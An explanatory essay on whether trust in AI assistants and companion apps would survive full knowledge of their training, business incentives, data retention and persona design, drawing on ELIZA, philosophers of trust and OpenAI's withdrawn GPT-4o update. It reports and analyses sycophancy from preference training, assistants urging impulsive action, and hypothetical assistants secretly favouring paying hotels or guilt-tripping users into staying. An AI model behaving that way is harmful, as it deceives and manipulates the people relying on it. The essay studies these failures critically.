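# Would user trust in AI assistants survive full knowledge of how they are built?

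## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary conversation. Companion apps use similar technology to offer a continuing relationship with a character, who may act as a friend or partner. People tell these products things they tell few people, and they act on the replies. They mostly don't know what the developer trained the system to do, how the company makes money, what happens to the conversation afterwards or how the character was created. Whether their trust would last if they did know is an open question. The oldest evidence concerns a chatbot from the 1960s.

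### Weizenbaum's two observations

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote the program ELIZA in the middle of that decade. A user typed a sentence, and the program scanned it for keywords, each of which had reply templates attached. If the sentence began "I am", the program could put the rest of it after "How long have you been". A user who typed "I am very unhappy these days" got back "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The procedure did not depend on what "unhappy" means.

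Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer stops seeing it as intelligent and starts seeing it as a curio. He wanted his paper to do this to ELIZA. The *ELIZA manual*, written for a later home version, similarly advises readers to play with the program before studying it, because afterwards "you may feel it is just a gimmick", though it says they may find "a different kind of fun".

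Ten years later, Weizenbaum described a case that points the other way. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (passage reproduced in Berry and Ciston, 2024), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and "surely knew it to be merely a computer program". After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

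The famous story is thinly documented, and its details vary. In the first printed version, in Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), the secretary asks to try the program. In a recording on the podcast 99% Invisible, he invites her to his office and sits her down at the keyboard. Berry and Ciston's research team searched MIT's archives for her name and discussed whether she might be fictional or a composite, before announcing in August 2024 that they were fairly certain who she was. More importantly, a person can know they are typing to a machine without knowing the rules by which it answers. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, says only that the people who credited ELIZA with understanding had "the opportunity to know" how it worked. If the secretary did ask Weizenbaum to stop reading over her shoulder, she may only have wanted privacy from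 her employer. IEEE Spectrum gives a stronger version, in which users still felt close to ELIZA after Weizenbaum had explained the mechanism to them, but it offers no numbers and names no users.

However, the two observations conflict less than they seem to. In 1966 Weizenbaum was writing about whether a program deserves to be judged intelligent, while the observation about his secretary concerns how she behaved. Someone can decide that ELIZA is only a curiosity and still want to be alone with it.

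### Four things a user might learn

One paper fully explained how ELIZA worked. A user of a current assistant has more to learn, and only part of it is about the program.

Knowing how an assistant is built includes knowing its training objectives, which are what the developer adjusted the system to do well. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) describes ChatGPT as drawing on patterns in text and on the preferences of human users to produce writing that it predicts will sound natural and meet the user's needs. Developers use those preferences in preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well with raters or users. A user who learns that other people's preferences helped shape the answer she sees may then notice that an answer people like and an answer that serves them can differ. She can't count on the assistant to teach her this, since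 the same paper discusses an exchange in which ChatGPT's own words, on its writers' reading, encourage users to misunderstand how the system works.

Engagement incentives are a company's financial reasons for wanting users to stay longer, come back more often or pick one option over another. Weizenbaum listed "to keep the conversation going" among the chief aims of ELIZA's therapist version, even if that meant hiding the program's misunderstandings, and he thought that aim had to change. ELIZA had no business model, but a company that relies on subscriptions or advertising has a commercial reason to keep that aim. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, imagine a user who regards her assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her tastes, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access to her.

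Data retention covers what the company keeps, for how long, and who may read or reuse it. For example, an ELIZA typescript dated 22 March 1965, in which someone tells the program that they are unhappy and want to get along with "father", is still in MIT's archives. Berry and Ciston could compare it with the published versions almost sixty years later, which the person who typed those lines probably did not expect.

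The last of the four is persona design, the choice of the name, tone and character that users meet. Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear ignorant of the most ordinary things without seeming stupid. When a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. She supplies the understanding herself, and the persona gives her a reason to keep doing so. Developers now create personas through training or standing instructions to the model, but users can still learn that someone chose the persona's manner for its effect.

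Full knowledge here means understanding all four facts together. Disclosure means telling users one or more of them, through a label, a warning, a lesson or a news report. Disclosure falls far short of full knowledge because people skip labels and can repeat a fact without seeing what it implies. Knowing one fact also changes how users understand the others. A warm persona is pleasant on its own, but it looks different to a user who has just learned that the company earns more the longer she talks.

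### Trust, reliance and the company behind the assistant

Most philosophers who write about trust hold that it is more than depending on something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that people depend on chairs and the weather without trusting either. Philosophers disagree about what else trust requires. For Annette Baier, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill. For Katherine Hawley, it is to rely on them to meet a commitment. In her example, a colleague always brings too much lunch and I eat the leftovers. I rely on the colleague, but I have no claim on the food unless we have made a plan to eat together. When a shelf we rely on gives way, we are disappointed, but we are not betrayed as we are when a friend we trust breaks a promise.

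On either account, it is doubtful that anyone can trust a chatbot, and some philosophers call the idea a category error. Manzini and colleagues collect several replies. First, users may trust a system indirectly, by trusting the people who built and checked it. Second, many users feel that they trust the system even though they are fully aware that it is a machine. Third, "reliance" implies regular behaviour, and AI systems are too unpredictable for the word to fit. The third reply is the weakest, since the weather is unpredictable too and people don't feel betrayed by it. The second matters most for the present question, because it describes a kind of trust that has already survived the knowledge that the system is a machine. The secretary knew this too, but it is not one of the four pieces of knowledge above.

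The first reply is to focus on the company, which is a less controversial object of trust. Karen Jones holds that only things with wills can earn trust, but she counts firms among them. So Manzini and colleagues, who all work for a developer of assistants (at Google DeepMind or Google Research), distinguish two targets of user trust, the assistant and its developer. They ask whether each is competent and whether it is aligned, meaning that it fits the user's values and interests.

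| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Can it do what the user expects of it? | Does what it does fit the user's values and interests? |
| The developer | Does the company know how to build such a system? | Do its motives and commitments fit the user's interests? |

The example of the traveller with the sponsored hotels shows why the four cells need to be separated. Her assistant may be excellent at finding rooms, and the company may be excellent at building assistants, but her mistake is in the right-hand column. Most of what full knowledge would add is in that column, so a user could learn all of it and still think, correctly, that the assistant is good at spreadsheets. A survey with only the question "How much do you trust this assistant?" combines all four cells into one number.

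On the accounts that Manzini and colleagues draw on, trust involves going beyond one's evidence, so the more a person knows, the less trust she needs. Hospital patients seldom know their surgeon's motives, but they have what some philosophers call confidence, which rests on licences, professional rules and the law. An informed user might likewise depend on an AI company within limits that someone else enforces, without trusting or distrusting it. Full knowledge would then have ended her trust without giving her a reason to stop using the assistant.

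### Three outcomes that can come apart

Trust can "survive" in at least three senses. Stated trust is what users report about a system's competence, honesty and good intentions, usually on a rating scale. Continued use is whether they come back, or say they will. Influence is how much the system changes what they believe, how they judge themselves or what they do.

Suppose a user named Dorota runs a hotel kitchen and talks to an assistant most nights after closing. For a month she has talked to it about a quarrel with her brother over their late father's flat. One morning she reads a newspaper article about how the company trains its model, and learns that users' ratings feed into it and that users tend to rate agreement highly. A week earlier she would have rated the assistant's honesty six out of seven in a survey. Now she rates it three. She still opens it that night, because it is one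 in the morning and nobody else is awake. She describes her brother's latest message, the assistant replies that he is being unreasonable, and because of that reply she decides not to ring him, as she otherwise would have.

Dorota's stated trust has halved, but her use of the assistant and its influence on her have not changed. She may not realize that it still influences her as much as before. After reading the article she feels wary, and she would probably tell an interviewer that she now treats the assistant's opinions more skeptically. To detect influence, a researcher has to compare what people do after hearing the assistant's view with what similar people do without hearing it.

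Other combinations are possible. A man who thinks his assistant honest and clever may still delete it when he learns how long the company keeps his messages. A student may use hers as much as ever but start checking its answers, so that only its influence drops. Weizenbaum's observations cover little of this. The one from 1966 is closest to stated trust, although it concerns intelligence. The secretary's request relates to use. Neither account records whether ELIZA's replies changed what anyone did.

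### Whether trust would last and whether it should

Predicting how users would react to full knowledge is separate from evaluating whether their trust deserves to last. Trust is warranted when it matches how competent the trusted party is and how well its aims fit the user's interests. Manzini and colleagues distinguish between trust that is reasonable on the user's evidence and trust in something that is in fact trustworthy, and a user can have either without the other. Disclosure changes the user's evidence, but it doesn't change the company's conduct unless the company reacts.

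Trust could therefore last when it should not, because the user did not understand the explanation or was too attached to act on it. It could also collapse without good reason. An explanation should weaken trust only if it undermines a reason for that trust. Knowing how a pocket calculator adds gives nobody a reason to doubt its sums. Weizenbaum's imagined observer stopped admiring ELIZA because he had admired it for its intelligence and learned from the explanation that it had none. This principle is close to Baier's test, which holds that a trust relationship is sound if it can survive each party knowing what the other relies on. Needless distrust also does harm. Manzini and colleagues worry that people who refuse a well-aligned assistant will miss real help with education or work, and that such refusals will be concentrated among groups whom earlier technologies served badly.

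### Why the evidence is indirect

No study has given users full knowledge and observed what they did next. Manzini and colleagues note that developers know far more than users about what a system optimises for and what safety checks it has been through, so an outside researcher could not write a complete briefing. Even the developer could not, since some behaviours of large models are discovered only when people try new inputs. Time is also an obstacle. Participants would need to understand four bodies of fact, some of them technical, and the users of most interest have months of conversation behind them, which researchers cannot assign at random. Manzini and colleagues also point out that laboratory studies tend to examine only trust in the system, not trust in the company that made it, which leaves out half of the table above.

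Existing sources each approximate part of the missing study. Philosophical tests can identify which discoveries ought to undermine trust, but they don't measure anyone's reaction. Company and legal documents help establish what an informed user would be reacting to. Surveys can compare people who know more with people who know less, but the two groups differ in other ways, and the answers capture stated trust far better than influence. Experiments make the groups comparable by giving a disclosure to some participants at random, but the disclosure is usually a single fact, and the assistant is one the participant started using a few minutes earlier. When the press, a lawsuit or a botched update reveals a product's design, the users have real attachments and something to lose, but the news often arrives together with a change to the product, and there is no matching group of users who never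 heard it.

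## Philosophical tests of whether trust can bear exposure

Trust is not always worth keeping. Conspirators depend on it as much as friends do, and a slave who betrays a master's trust may deserve praise. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Baier complained that the few philosophers who had discussed trust took it to be good and betraying it to be wrong. She wanted a way to tell decent trust from corrupt trust, and she used the example of a marriage to develop one.

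### From a marriage to a general test

In Baier's example, an old-fashioned father leaves the daily care of the children to their mother. He gives her discretion because she has to decide things from moment to moment, and he may dislike some of her decisions. His trust is still sensible as long as he has reason to think she is looking after what he wants looked after. Even if she loves the children, his trust should end if he discovers that her wishes for them conflict with his and that she is willing to sacrifice his, for instance by deliberately raising the daughters to overthrow patriarchs like him.

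Baier then supposes that the wife would lose her income and her children if her husband caught her. He can still trust her if he thinks that she has some goodwill towards him and that her loyal motives will outweigh the others. If he decides that only fear keeps her dutiful, he no longer trusts her and relies instead on his power to punish. The wife may keep the arrangement going by hiding what she does. Baier thinks "something is morally rotten" in the relationship if either of them depends on such threats or concealment. Her first version of the test is therefore that decent trust does not depend on successful threats against the trusted person or on that person's successful cover-ups.

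Baier generalised this by observing that threats and cover-ups both tend to stop working when the other party knows about them. This is obvious for cover-ups. Threats weaken too, because a wife of normal pride who realises that her husband is counting on her fear will look for ways to become less vulnerable to him. Similarly, a husband becomes harder to charm once he learns that his wife counts on charming him into forgiveness. Baier concluded that a trust relationship is morally bad to the extent that either party relies on qualities in the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. She called this an expressibility test.

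Love, concern for a shared good and professional pride usually survive the discovery that someone is relying on them, and may grow. A plumber who hears that his customers count on his pride in his work has no reason to take less pride in it, because that pride already leads him towards what they want. Relying on someone's gullibility works only while they fail to notice it, and relying on their fear works only while they see no way out. Baier also listed states that may or may not survive exposure, including good nature, generosity, forgivingness and inattention. They may survive when both parties have them, but a wife who always does the forgiving may stop when she learns that her husband has been counting on it.

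A reader of Baier's draft objected that she was turning personal relationships into contracts with all the terms written out. She replied that a contract lists the services each side will receive, whereas her test leaves the services vague and concerns the states of mind each side counts on. This distinction matters for software because a company can deliver everything in its terms of service and still depend on a weakness in its users that those terms don't cover.

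### What a company might rely on in its users

The easiest case is satisfaction with good work. A user asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula, the formula works, and she renews her subscription. Her trust doesn't change if she learns that the company wants her money and was counting on this. Baier observed that customers can rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to make him guard against poisoned food, and can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least while that wish doesn't conflict with his profits. The same condition applies to an AI company. Satisfaction passes the test as long as the work that pleases users also serves their interests.

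A liking for agreement is more troublesome. Dorota, the kitchen manager, took her assistant's view of her brother as an assessment of the quarrel until she read about the assistant's training. If it would have sided with her whatever the facts, its support is weak evidence that she is right. To the extent that the company depends on her mistaking agreement for judgement, it depends on something close to gullibility, and the relationship fails the test. She may still enjoy the agreement, since people can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it.

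Loneliness shows a flaw in the wording of the test. Learning that a companion app makes money from lonely people doesn't make anyone less lonely, so if the test counts only qualities that knowledge would weaken against a relationship, an app that relies on loneliness passes easily. Sometimes it should, since a company may offer conversation to lonely people much as a restaurant offers food to hungry ones, and can say so. But another company might earn more when its users stay lonely and design its product accordingly. Its users might learn this and stay, as a wife with no income of her own may stay with a husband whose threats she fully understands.

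Baier noted that people in unjust systems often have to leave what they value within reach of those whose interests oppose theirs. They then act "as if they trusted" while feeling proper distrust. A lonely user who stays because she has nobody else to talk to may be doing the same. If so, her continued use would not mean that her trust has passed the test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes a similar point in arguing against the political theorist Russell Hardin. Hardin holds that trustworthy people treat the truster's interests as part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. The entry's counterexample is a sexist employer who treats his women employees well because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. He meets Hardin's definition, but the women would deny that he was trustworthy if they knew the main reason he employed them. A subscription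 company also wants to keep its users, so it has a reason to look after many of their interests, but it has much less reason to look after an interest that users don't know is at stake.

A company whose data policy goes unread relies on users' inattention, which a user can fix by reading the policy. If the policy allows roughly what she would have guessed, her inattention saved her some time and did her no harm. If it allows uses that she and many others would refuse, and the company expects few people to look, then the company is relying on their ignorance. One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask whether the company would lose anything if every user read the policy.

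The test also applies to what users rely on in the company. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) considered people who do what others trust them to do only because they fear the consequences of being found out. She thought that anyone who learned this would have good reason to stop trusting them, though not necessarily to stop relying on them. A company that guards its users' messages only because it fears fines is in the same position.

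### Pride, proper ignorance and third parties

Baier assumed a normal psychology in which people resent being exploited. She took the idea from Plato, who called the spirited part of the soul *thumos*. She admitted that if people lack this spirit, "all sorts of horrendous forms of trust may pass my test". This is a serious possibility for digital products, because a user who believes that every company misuses her data may feel nothing when she learns that the company whose product she uses does too. Anyone who measured only whether she came back could not tell her resignation from sound trust. Baier also noted that some people tolerate being taken advantage of far more than others. The same design could therefore pass her test with one user and fail it with another, which makes it hard to give a single verdict on a product with millions of users.

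A company can properly keep some things secret from users. Citizens who trust intelligence officers do so knowing that the officers keep secrets from them. Similarly, an AI company might hide how it detects people who use its assistant for fraud. Honest users would probably want it to, because publishing the method would help fraudsters. They can know that the company keeps the method secret, and why, without knowing the method itself. It would not be proper for the company to hide a commission that hotels pay it, because that secrecy would benefit the company at the user's expense.

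Baier worried that she had considered only two people at a time, although any relationship of trust sits in a network of others. A person using an assistant deals with at least a model and a company. She may feel that she relies on the assistant's patience, but the company is the one relying on her. If the assistant has no motives of its own, we have to examine the motives of whoever made its design choices. The network also includes the company's investors, perhaps its advertisers, and Dorota's brother, since the assistant has received a good deal of information about him without his consent. If we test one pair at a time, we could approve of Dorota's relationship with the company and miss what the company does to her brother.

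She also thought the test barely applied to brief encounters, such as those between strangers in a library. A single question about train times gives a company little to rely on. The test applies much better to a companion app that someone has used every night for a year.

Five years after the paper, Baier had lost much of her confidence in the test. In a footnote to the lectures she called it "unusable" and said that it assumed a better understanding of human motives than anyone has. It had taken self-understanding "too much on trust". This criticism applies less to AI companies than to their users, because companies leave written evidence of their incentives in contracts, accounts and product targets, which spouses seldom do. Users understand their own motives no better than before. A man may say that he trusts his assistant because it is accurate when he actually returns for its tone,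 and then asking him whether his reasons would survive exposure tests the wrong reasons.

### The fragile plant

Baier ended her 1986 paper with a warning about using the test at all: "Trust is a fragile plant, which may not endure inspection of its roots", even if the roots were quite healthy beforehand. She thought some forms of trust would survive if both parties suddenly understood everything, but not if they came to understand it slowly and perhaps painfully, as people actually do.

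The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the remark with monitoring. Someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home from work, but then secretly follows the car to check, has stopped trusting him even if he does drive straight home. A parent who buys extra insurance before lending a teenager the car can still trust the teenager. Reading a company's data policy before signing up is more like buying the insurance, while checking every reply for signs of manipulation is more like following the car.

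The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a subtler example, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Trusting people shows that we think well of them, and they tend to honour the trust because they want to keep our good opinion. But someone who consciously uses this need for esteem to get what she wants from people is arguably no longer trusting them. Thinking about what a healthy relationship depends on can therefore change the relationship.

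Suppose a newspaper explains how a company trains its assistant, and many readers stop trusting the assistant. They may have learned something that justified this reaction, or a month of suspicious articles may have made them wary of a product that had served them well. The loss of trust alone doesn't show which happened, so it doesn't prove that the trust was unsound.

Some failures can still be informative despite this warning. A researcher could tell some users a damaging fact and others a harmless one, explained at the same length and in the same tone. If both groups lost trust equally, the inspection would be the more likely cause. If only the users told the damaging fact lost trust, that fact would be the more likely cause. Users' explanations would also help a little. A user who says "It agrees with everybody" has identified a fault in their earlier reason for trust, while one who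 says "I just can't look at it the same way" has not.

Trust in a company is also probably less fragile than trust in a husband. Spouses can take checking as an insult, and the person who checks may come to feel like a detective. Depositors don't usually trust a bank less because auditors visit it. The warning applies more to a user who is attached to a companion character, since looking closely at how the character works may spoil the conversation even if she finds nothing objectionable.

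Baier's practical advice was not to apply the test until some distrust already existed. She recognized that anyone who waits is making a risky bet that the surrounding system is just. Her lectures contain a good reason not to make that bet. Exploitation, she wrote, may be "unnoticed for long periods because it is bland and friendly". Assistants are friendly nearly all the time, so their users would get few of the warning signs that are supposed to prompt the test.

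### How the user came to believe it

Two other philosophers, Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss, discussed a test for beliefs instead of relationships. The test is whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Both were responding to critical theory, a tradition in social philosophy that tries to free people from beliefs that help keep them under someone else's power.

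A bad origin doesn't make a belief false. Quentin Skinner, reviewing Geuss's *The Idea of a Critical Theory* in The New York Review of Books, used Geuss's argument for this against the critical theorist Jürgen Habermas. Habermas thought that if people saw that they had acquired their political beliefs under coercion rather than in free debate, they would find those beliefs "reflectively unacceptable". Geuss answered that a belief's origin in the experience of one social class is at best a more or less reliable sign that it presents that class's interest as everyone's. The belief is at fault only if it is false, and someone still has to show that it is.

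This is one of three criticisms of illusory beliefs that Geuss found in Habermas, according to a review in the London Review of Books. Such a belief may not match the world, it may have origins that we would reject on reflection, or it may have consequences that we would reject. A user's belief that her assistant is honest could face any of these objections. Skinner adds that even true beliefs can support an unjust arrangement by drawing attention away from the injustice. A company might say only true things about how clever and helpful its assistant is, and its users might never think to ask who pays for the recommendations.

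Williams made the test more precise by admitting that power plays a part in many good beliefs. Children learn arithmetic because adults make them sit in a classroom. When the children grow up and understand this, they still trust arithmetic, partly because their lessons also taught them how to check it.

His main example concerns people who believe that their society is just because its more powerful members taught them so. They begin to question their teachers' authority and notice that it comes from the system whose justice is in question. They can also see why the teachers would believe and teach that the society is just even if it were not. They then have no reason to accept the lesson unless they find independent support for it.

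A user could go through the same steps. She believes that the company behind her assistant has her interests at heart, and when she tries to remember why, she recalls that she once asked the assistant and it reassured her. The reassurance is good evidence only if the company made the assistant answer such questions honestly, which is part of what she wanted to know. If the company would have had a motive to produce the same reassurance whether or not it was true, she should look for evidence elsewhere. Her belief that the assistant is good at French could easily survive the same examination, because a French friend has read the letters it helped her write.

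This test and Baier's can give opposite results. Suppose a man started trusting an assistant after it prepared several tax returns that his accountant then found to be correct. His trust in its tax advice passes this test, because understanding how he came to trust it gives him no reason to stop. But if the company now keeps his subscription mainly because he has forgotten that he pays for it, the relationship fails Baier's test, because the company is relying on him not to notice.

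Williams saw a difficulty in the word "understand". If the user examines her belief in the light of everything else she now believes, including that the company means well, she will accept almost any account of how she came to hold it. But if a critic supplies entirely different standards, the outcome will depend mostly on the critic. Williams proposed starting with people's present beliefs and letting them question these in stages. This makes the test fairer, but the result depends on which questions they think to ask.

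### Whether the company could defend its policy in public

Publicity tests start from the conduct of the more powerful party. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if making its principle public would defeat its purpose. For example, a plan to break a treaty when convenient works only if the other side doesn't know about it. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls set a related condition for the principles that govern a whole society. People should choose them assuming that everyone will know them, which excludes any that work only when most citizens believe something else.

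Sissela Bok applied the idea to lying in her 1978 book *Lying*. Liars are poor judges of their own excuses, so she asked whether reasonable people would accept a justification made in public, including people who take the point of view of the deceived. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein applied the idea of publicity to everyday policy in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice that predictably affects what people choose without removing any options, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. Thaler and Sunstein held that a government should not adopt a policy it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. Automatic enrolment will still work if the employer announces it and explains the reason.

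These versions can give different results when applied to an assistant. A company might train a companion character to sound hurt when a user says goodnight, because users then stay longer. Announcing this might not defeat its purpose, since some lonely users would still find it hard to leave. The practice could therefore pass Kant's test. Bok's would be much harder to pass, because the company would have to justify the practice to reasonable people who imagined themselves as the user. A company that taught its assistant to be polite because people dislike rudeness would have little trouble passing either test.

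A general announcement has limits too. Thaler and Sunstein objected to subliminal messages even if officials disclosed their use in advance, because nobody can see the influence while it is happening. Similarly, a user may know that a company designed her assistant's warm manner and still be unable to tell which sentences in a reply were shaped by that design. It matters a great deal whether publicity requires her to know about the practice or to notice each instance, because a company can easily provide only the first.

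Kant himself pointed out another weakness. A principle that can be stated openly may still be unjust, because a party with overwhelming power has no need to hide its intentions. An AI company whose users have nowhere else to go could publish terms that nobody would accept if they had an alternative.

### When openness does harm

All three kinds of test treat the ability to withstand exposure as a good sign. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, questioned this assumption in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She observed that public institutions had become more open without any clear gain in public trust. In her view, deception is the main threat to trust, and openness can make deception worse. People who know that their writing will be published may write evasively. Large amounts of information that readers can't sort or check also add to their uncertainty.

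C. Thi Nguyen took the argument further in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021). Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If experts must justify everything they do to the public, they may invent reasons that the public will accept. Worse, they may stop doing whatever they can't easily explain, which defeats the purpose of consulting experts. Similarly, a developer of AI assistants under pressure to show its good intentions might aim for scores that look good in a public report and neglect qualities that only specialists can recognise.

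These objections are strong against some demands for transparency but weaker against the tests. Baier required only that the parties' reasons for relying on each other "could in principle" be shared, so a relationship can pass her test without anyone publishing anything. Nguyen's argument also applies better to technical judgement than to motives. Few users could follow the mathematics of training a model, but anyone can understand that a hotel paid to appear first. The difficulty of the science therefore doesn't justify a company's silence about its commissions.

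Nguyen accepted that openness is a powerful defence against bias and corruption. He described a conflict between two goods, trust in experts and protection from them. One way to ease this conflict is to let qualified inspectors examine what the public can't judge. Users then have to trust the inspectors, and Baier doubted that adding watchers always helps, because somebody must watch them too. She preferred to design positions so that the people in them have less opportunity and less temptation to abuse trust. Her example was the United States Constitution, which mixes trust with checks. It gives judges great discretion for life but limits how long a president can serve.

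Williams acknowledged that reasonable people can believe no ambitious society could keep going if its members fully understood what they were doing, though he hoped they were wrong. Anyone who shares this doubt will think that some good relationships must fail every test of this kind, and will want to know what people would lose along with their illusions.

### What a pass or a failure would establish

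If a company's relationship with its users fails Baier's test, the company depends on something that would not last if users knew about it, such as their ignorance of a commission. This is a moral fault in the relationship, but the assistant may still give good answers. A drop in trust after a news story is not enough to show the fault, because the way users found out may have caused the drop. To show the fault, somebody has to identify what the company was relying on.

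Passing such a test is weaker evidence of well-founded trust than it appears. People may stay after learning everything because they are resigned or have no alternative. Trust also gives people "blinkered vision", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so someone who trusts her brother will resist evidence that he has hurt anyone. Similarly, a devoted user may learn exactly how a company built her companion and explain it all away.

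If a user's belief fails the test of Williams and Geuss, she loses her reason for holding it, but the failure doesn't show that the belief is false. For example, a company that reassured her through its own assistant may still be honest. She can look for better evidence, and should suspend judgement until she finds some. If the belief passes, she may keep it until she thinks of a better question.

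None of these tests depends on predicting what most users would do, and the publicity tests depend least on how users react. A company is at fault if it could not justify a practice to the people affected, even if they never find out or find out and don't change their behavior.

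## What the record shows about training and persona design

To judge whether a company relies on its users' ignorance, people first need to know what the company did. A good deal about training and persona design is public. Developers describe their methods in papers, release notes and occasionally public apologies, and outside researchers repeat parts of the process on models they can adjust. Companies mostly keep the exact settings behind their commercial assistants private.

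### From predicting text to answering questions

A developer begins by training a neural network to predict text. The network processes an enormous amount of writing and, at every point, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program then adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the right token's probability, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Grammar, facts and common phrases help lower the penalty, so the network learns them. The resulting network only continues text. Someone who typed "What should I put on a burn?" might get back a second question, because questions often come in lists.

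In the next step, imitation, OpenAI trains the model on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models" (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of good answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explains that the company's models could continue any text, and that it has trained them on conversations in which they play a single participant, the assistant. The assistant's character starts to form at this stage, since a model trained on answers full of apologies will also apologise a lot.

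Preference training comes last. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers trained a second network, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. They then trained the assistant to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

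### How a mild preference becomes a habit

The reward model gives each answer a number, r. Developers usually connect these numbers to raters' choices with a rule that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives a probability of one half. Rearranged, it gives the reward gap that matches any observed split among raters, rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer answer A.

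Suppose two answers about a family quarrel are equally accurate, but raters pick the one that agrees more with the user 60% of the time. The reward gap between the answers is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers don't let a model chase reward without limit, because it may drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, so that training aims for the highest value of

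average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β is the strength of the penalty and the distance is a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. At the optimum, the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If the original model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the agreeable answer exp(0.405/0.1) times as often as the other. That is 1.5 to the tenth power, between 57 and 58.

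| Raters who prefer the agreeable answer | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |

These raters chose the response that took the user's side 60% of the time. With a penalty of strength 1, the trained model would reproduce that 60–40 split. Weakening the penalty turns the same preference into an assistant that takes the user's side 98% of the time, which none of the raters asked for.

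This calculation leaves out a great deal. A real assistant has countless possible answers, the reward model makes mistakes, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum. The value of 0.1 is only illustrative. The result also depends on the original model. If it had given the agreeable answer 1% of the time, the trained model would give it about 37% of the time. The rule also gives the same result whether each rater prefers agreement 60% of the time or 60% of raters always prefer it and the rest never do.

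Most importantly, two answers are seldom equally accurate. Suppose that the agreeable answer is wrong, and that the rewards for agreement and accuracy simply add up. If raters notice the error and would choose a correct answer over a wrong one 80% of the time, accuracy adds 1.39 to the correct answer's reward, which outweighs agreement. If the error is subtle and they would choose the correct answer only 55% of the time, accuracy adds only 0.20, and a model trained to the optimum gives the agreeable, wrong answer nearly eight times as often as the correct one. Preference training is therefore most likely to produce flattery on questions whose answers raters can't check, such as whether Dorota's brother is being unreasonable.

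### The update that OpenAI withdrew

According to OpenAI, users' ratings probably helped to make one version of ChatGPT too agreeable. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that some users later pleaded with it to keep. It began to withdraw the update three days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had made the model overly supportive but disingenuous. In a longer account on 2 May, it added that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

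OpenAI explained that it scores answers with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

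A thumbs-up is a cruder measure than the comparison in the worked example because the user sees only one answer, with no better one beside it. She also tends to press the button before she has acted on the advice. Dorota could give a thumbs-up to a reply about her brother long before she knew how not ringing him would hurt her.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". A small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on their response. But their approval was poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, because OpenAI had just trained it partly on what users approve of.

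OpenAI's account is credible because it admits something against the company's interest, but it doesn't show how much the user ratings contributed. OpenAI wrote that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift and that each of the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish the weights of its reward signals or the results of training without the ratings. A user who blamed the whole episode on the ratings would be claiming more than OpenAI did.

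### Warmth can do it without ratings

Flattery can also come from giving a model a friendly manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in Nature. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real user conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies. No rater chose between answers during this added training.

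The researchers gave the original and warm versions questions with checkable answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer on these plain questions by 7.4 percentage points on average, which is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's summary.

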